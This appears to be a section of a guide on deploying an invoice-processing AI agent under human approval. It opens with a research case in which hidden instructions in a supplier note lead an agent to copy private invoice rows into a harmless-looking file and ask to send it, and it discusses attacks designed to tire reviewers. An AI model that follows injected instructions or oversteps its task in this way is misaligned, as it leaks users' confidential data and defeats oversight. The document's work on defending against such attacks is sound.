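*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who asks an agent to reconcile supplier invoices and send an outside auditor only the summary totals. A supplier's note contains hidden instructions, and the agent copies the individual invoice rows into a file called report.csv. It then asks for permission to send the file to the auditor. The tool and the recipient are permitted and the file name looks harmless, so the person reviewing the request can't tell that it would send the invoice rows the user wanted to keep private.

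The invoice agent should therefore have no general permission to send email, even at stage 5. A program can send suppliers a few standard messages, such as a request for a missing order number, and fill in the details from each supplier's own records. A person should write any other message.

The order of the stages also needs more thought when files are confidential. For invoices, reading is the safer permission, because the agent can make expensive mistakes only once it can pay. With medical or personnel files, irreversible harm can begin at the shadow run, as soon as real files reach the model provider or the logs. A hospital should therefore ask for its strictest evidence before the shadow run, even though the agent can't yet change anything.

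### People approve out of habit

Stage 3 depends on staff reading what they approve, but few clerks will stay attentive when nearly every draft is correct. Reviewing 10,000 invoices a month at two minutes each also takes about 333 hours, roughly the working time of two people.

Research on other kinds of agents shows how user review can fail. The software practitioners in *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) said they became less careful over time, clicked through familiar prompts and sometimes skipped the review when in a hurry. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents that had damaged files and found that failures of user review contributed to 105. In 80 reports the user had approved everything automatically, and in 31 the prompt didn't explain what the command would do to the files.

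In experiments, people also often approve harmful actions. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026), participants who reviewed an agent's actions as it worked approved 96 of the 238 that went beyond its task, or 40.3 per cent. Participants who relied instead on permission rules they had written in advance blocked even less.

An attacker can take advantage of this. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) cites Google DeepMind work that anticipates attacks designed to tire reviewers or show them harmless-looking summaries. A fraudulent supplier could send forty routine invoices before the one that carries the attack.

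### Give reviewers fewer and better requests

Hossain and colleagues tested four approval screens on 80 volunteers, who made 960 decisions in total. Half of the requests were harmful.

| What the reviewer saw | Harmful requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| The exact details of the action as well | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
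| The user's original limits and a full log as well | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
| The same facts, arranged to show the consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

Most of the improvement came from giving people more information. The benefit of arranging it around the consequence is uncertain. After statistical adjustment, harmful approvals were 7.9 percentage points lower with that arrangement, but the data are compatible with anything from 19.7 points lower to 3.8 points higher. In real work, harmful requests are much rarer than one in two, so reviewers will probably miss a larger share of them.

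The best screen quoted the user's original restriction and showed the exact action from a trusted log instead of the agent's description. It also stated the combined effect of that action and the earlier steps, with links to the evidence. For an invoice, it might show: "Pay €4,180 to the account on file since 2021. Order 7731 has €4,180 open. The warehouse received 300 of 400 boxes." The clerk can see that the supplier has billed for 100 boxes the warehouse hasn't received.

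*Let the Agent Do It?* also suggests telling reviewers whether they can undo an action. For a payment, the screen could show that it goes to the bank at noon on Thursday and that a clerk can cancel it until then. Reviewers should be able to correct a draft as well as accept or reject it. According to the Singapore Consensus, Amazon's Bedrock Agents offers this by handing control to a person who can change the details before the action runs.

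A good suggestion can still make people less critical. In a randomised study by Gallifant and colleagues, 17 research staff labelled notes with and without an agent's help. With help, their median time fell from 428 to 242 seconds and they agreed with each other much more often. Gallifant and colleagues caution that this agreement may partly come from people accepting the same suggestion without checking it. For the largest payments, a clerk should therefore read the amount from the invoice and type it in before seeing the agent's figure.

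The company can measure how carefully staff review drafts by planting errors. If a program adds 50 wrong payment drafts a month to the queue and staff approve ten, the approval step is missing about a fifth of such errors. The program must block these payments even if staff approve them, and staff should know that the test exists.

Once most invoices are automatic, reviewing a random 5 per cent takes about 17 hours a month instead of 333. If 50 of the 10,000 payments are wrong, the sample has about a 92 per cent chance of including at least one of them, but if only one is wrong, the chance is 5 per cent. Staff therefore also have to review every risky case, such as new suppliers, changed bank accounts and large amounts. If 20 invoices a month show a new account, a ten-minute phone call to each supplier adds a little over three hours.

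Software should block whatever it can recognise as forbidden before a person sees it. Hossain and colleagues also tested their monitor as an automatic block, without the volunteers. With one agent, the share of runs in which a harmful action took effect fell from 43.3 to 5.0 per cent.

### Going back a stage, or stopping for good

When a limit in the table is broken, the company should reduce the agent's permissions first and investigate afterwards. An administrator removes the newest permission in the accounting system, and the agent returns to the previous stage. Changing the agent's instructions isn't enough, because its login would still have that permission.

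The team then has to find out what else the fault affected. It lists every action taken under the agent's identity since the last full check, cancels pending payments and restores the changed records. It should also search the order notes for text copied from the hostile invoice. Before the agent returns to the higher stage, the team must fix the cause and collect new results at the lower stage.

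Some results should end the project. If the agent has to return to an earlier stage twice for the same reason, the company probably doesn't understand the fault. If checking the drafts takes as long as entering the invoices by hand, the agent saves no time. Staff may also keep approving planted errors after several changes to the review screen. The company can then keep using the agent to read invoices and fill in a form, with no access to live systems.

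The company can stop using the agent only if someone can take over its work. Clerks who have approved drafts for a year may have forgotten how to handle a part-delivery, and the company may have given some of them other jobs. Once a quarter, the accounts department should process a full day's invoices, about 480, without the agent and record how long it takes.
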